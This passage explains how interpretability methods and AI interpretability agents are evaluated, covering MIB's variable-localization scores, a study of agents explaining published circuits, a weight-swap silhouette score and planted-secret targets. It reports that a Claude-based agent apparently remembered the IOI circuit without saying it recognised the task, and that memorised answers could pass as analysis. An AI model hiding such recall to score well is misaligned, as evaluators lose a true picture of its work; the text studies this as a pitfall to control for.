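In the causal variable localization track, the method has to find where the network stores a variable, such as the continent of a city. A featurizer converts an activation vector into a new set of features, and the method selects those that hold the variable. The experimenters then copy these features from one run into another. If they copy the continent from a run on Tokyo into a run on Paris, the model should place Paris in Asia but still give its language as French. The score is the share of swaps that produce the expected output.

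For the continent variable in Llama, copying the whole vector scored 53% on average across layers. Selecting individual numbers from the vector scored 68%, and sparse autoencoder features scored 64%. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions from examples of the desired swaps, reached 75%. Two new variants of DAS with non-linear functions reached 83% and 84%. The carried digit in addition was harder to isolate. In Gemma, DAS scored 31% on it, barely above the 29% for copying the whole vector.

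Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible featurizer might find almost any variable, including one the network does not have. Such a featurizer resembles a probe that learns the task from its labels, although intervening with the featurizer does change the network's output. Arad and colleagues call for more controls to check that the variable comes from the model. One such control would be to train the same featurizer on a network with random weights, as Zhang and Bowman did with probes.

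The score also does not show how a method found a circuit. Researchers have published the IOI circuit of GPT-2 Small, one of MIB's models, so a language model that had memorised the circuit could submit the right components without analysing anything. The new names and objects in MIB's private test set do not change which components matter.

### Agreement with published findings

AI agents can now run interpretability experiments, and a natural way to grade them is to check whether their conclusions match published research. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and explain why agreement is a weak test. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six circuits from earlier papers and asked it to explain what each component does. The agent used tools such as the logit lens and activation patching, making about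 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 matched the explanations to the published ones.

The agent and a simpler system that interpreted a fixed set of results in one pass both appeared competitive with human experts. The agent had designed new prompts to test its hypotheses, but a score based only on final descriptions doesn't measure that. Chance may also have contributed to these results, because the judge chose from a short list of published descriptions. One circuit had only two, so random matching would be right about half the time.

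The published findings may be incomplete. Earlier researchers described one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in the model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that described this head more accurately could lose points for disagreeing with the published finding.

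An agent may also remember the answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without giving it any experimental results, it listed specific heads and their functions. Claude had given little sign of this during the analysis, where it did not say that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and gave imperfect answers. It could also guess a plausible account of another circuit that it did not claim to know. Asking for the answer before providing any evidence is therefore a useful control, but an agent that denies knowing the answer may still remember it.

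To test whether Claude was using the evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy on the IOI circuit changed little until shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell substantially, so memory alone cannot explain the performance. Accuracy may have held up at lower noise levels because Claude remembered the circuit or because it could still detect the pattern. The drop does not rule out that memory helped when the evidence was good, because Claude may have trusted misleading results over what it remembered. An unpublished circuit would be a cleaner test, as long as its function is also hard to guess.

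Haklay and colleagues propose a score that needs no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. For each pair of heads, they swap the weights that determine which tokens a head attends to, and separately those that determine what information it passes on from those tokens. They measure how much each swap changes the model's next-word probabilities, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, and average the two results to get the distance between the heads. A good grouping puts heads with small distances between them together. A head's silhouette score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is its average distance to the rest of its group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group. The score ranges from −1 to 1.

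Across five circuits, random groupings had average silhouette scores between −0.28 and −0.18, while the published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21. The agent's averages ranged from −0.13 to 0.07, better than random but mostly below the published groupings. Groupings with higher silhouette scores usually agreed more closely with the published ones, though there was almost no relationship for the Pythia circuit.

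This measure can reward a correct grouping that differs from the published one, but it doesn't evaluate the descriptions, so an agent could group the heads well and describe every group wrongly. An agent could also earn the published grouping's score by remembering that grouping. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept that does not solve all the problems they identify.

### Control against realism

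The more control researchers have over the right answer, the less the target tends to resemble a model people use. In a small network with a compiled program, they know the whole mechanism. In Pando, they know the decision rule but not how the network carries it out. A language model with one planted secret is more realistic, but its narrow training may make the secret unusually easy to read. An ordinary model avoids this problem, but researchers seldom have an independent record of what it knows. MIB compromises by using ordinary language models on tasks simple enough for researchers to write down the relevant variables.

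Researchers can test methods at several levels of control. They could plant one fact in a target model, then ten, then several hundred, and mix increasing amounts of ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. They could also compare prompts that require the planted fact with prompts that only mention the person it describes. At each step, they would run the same method and baselines with the same budgets, and check that the target still knows the facts. They could then use same-token tests to extend the comparison to ordinary models, with labels based on repeated runs.

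Measuring how quickly the gain declines would be more informative than a single score, because it would indicate how far success with one secret carries over to a model that knows many facts.
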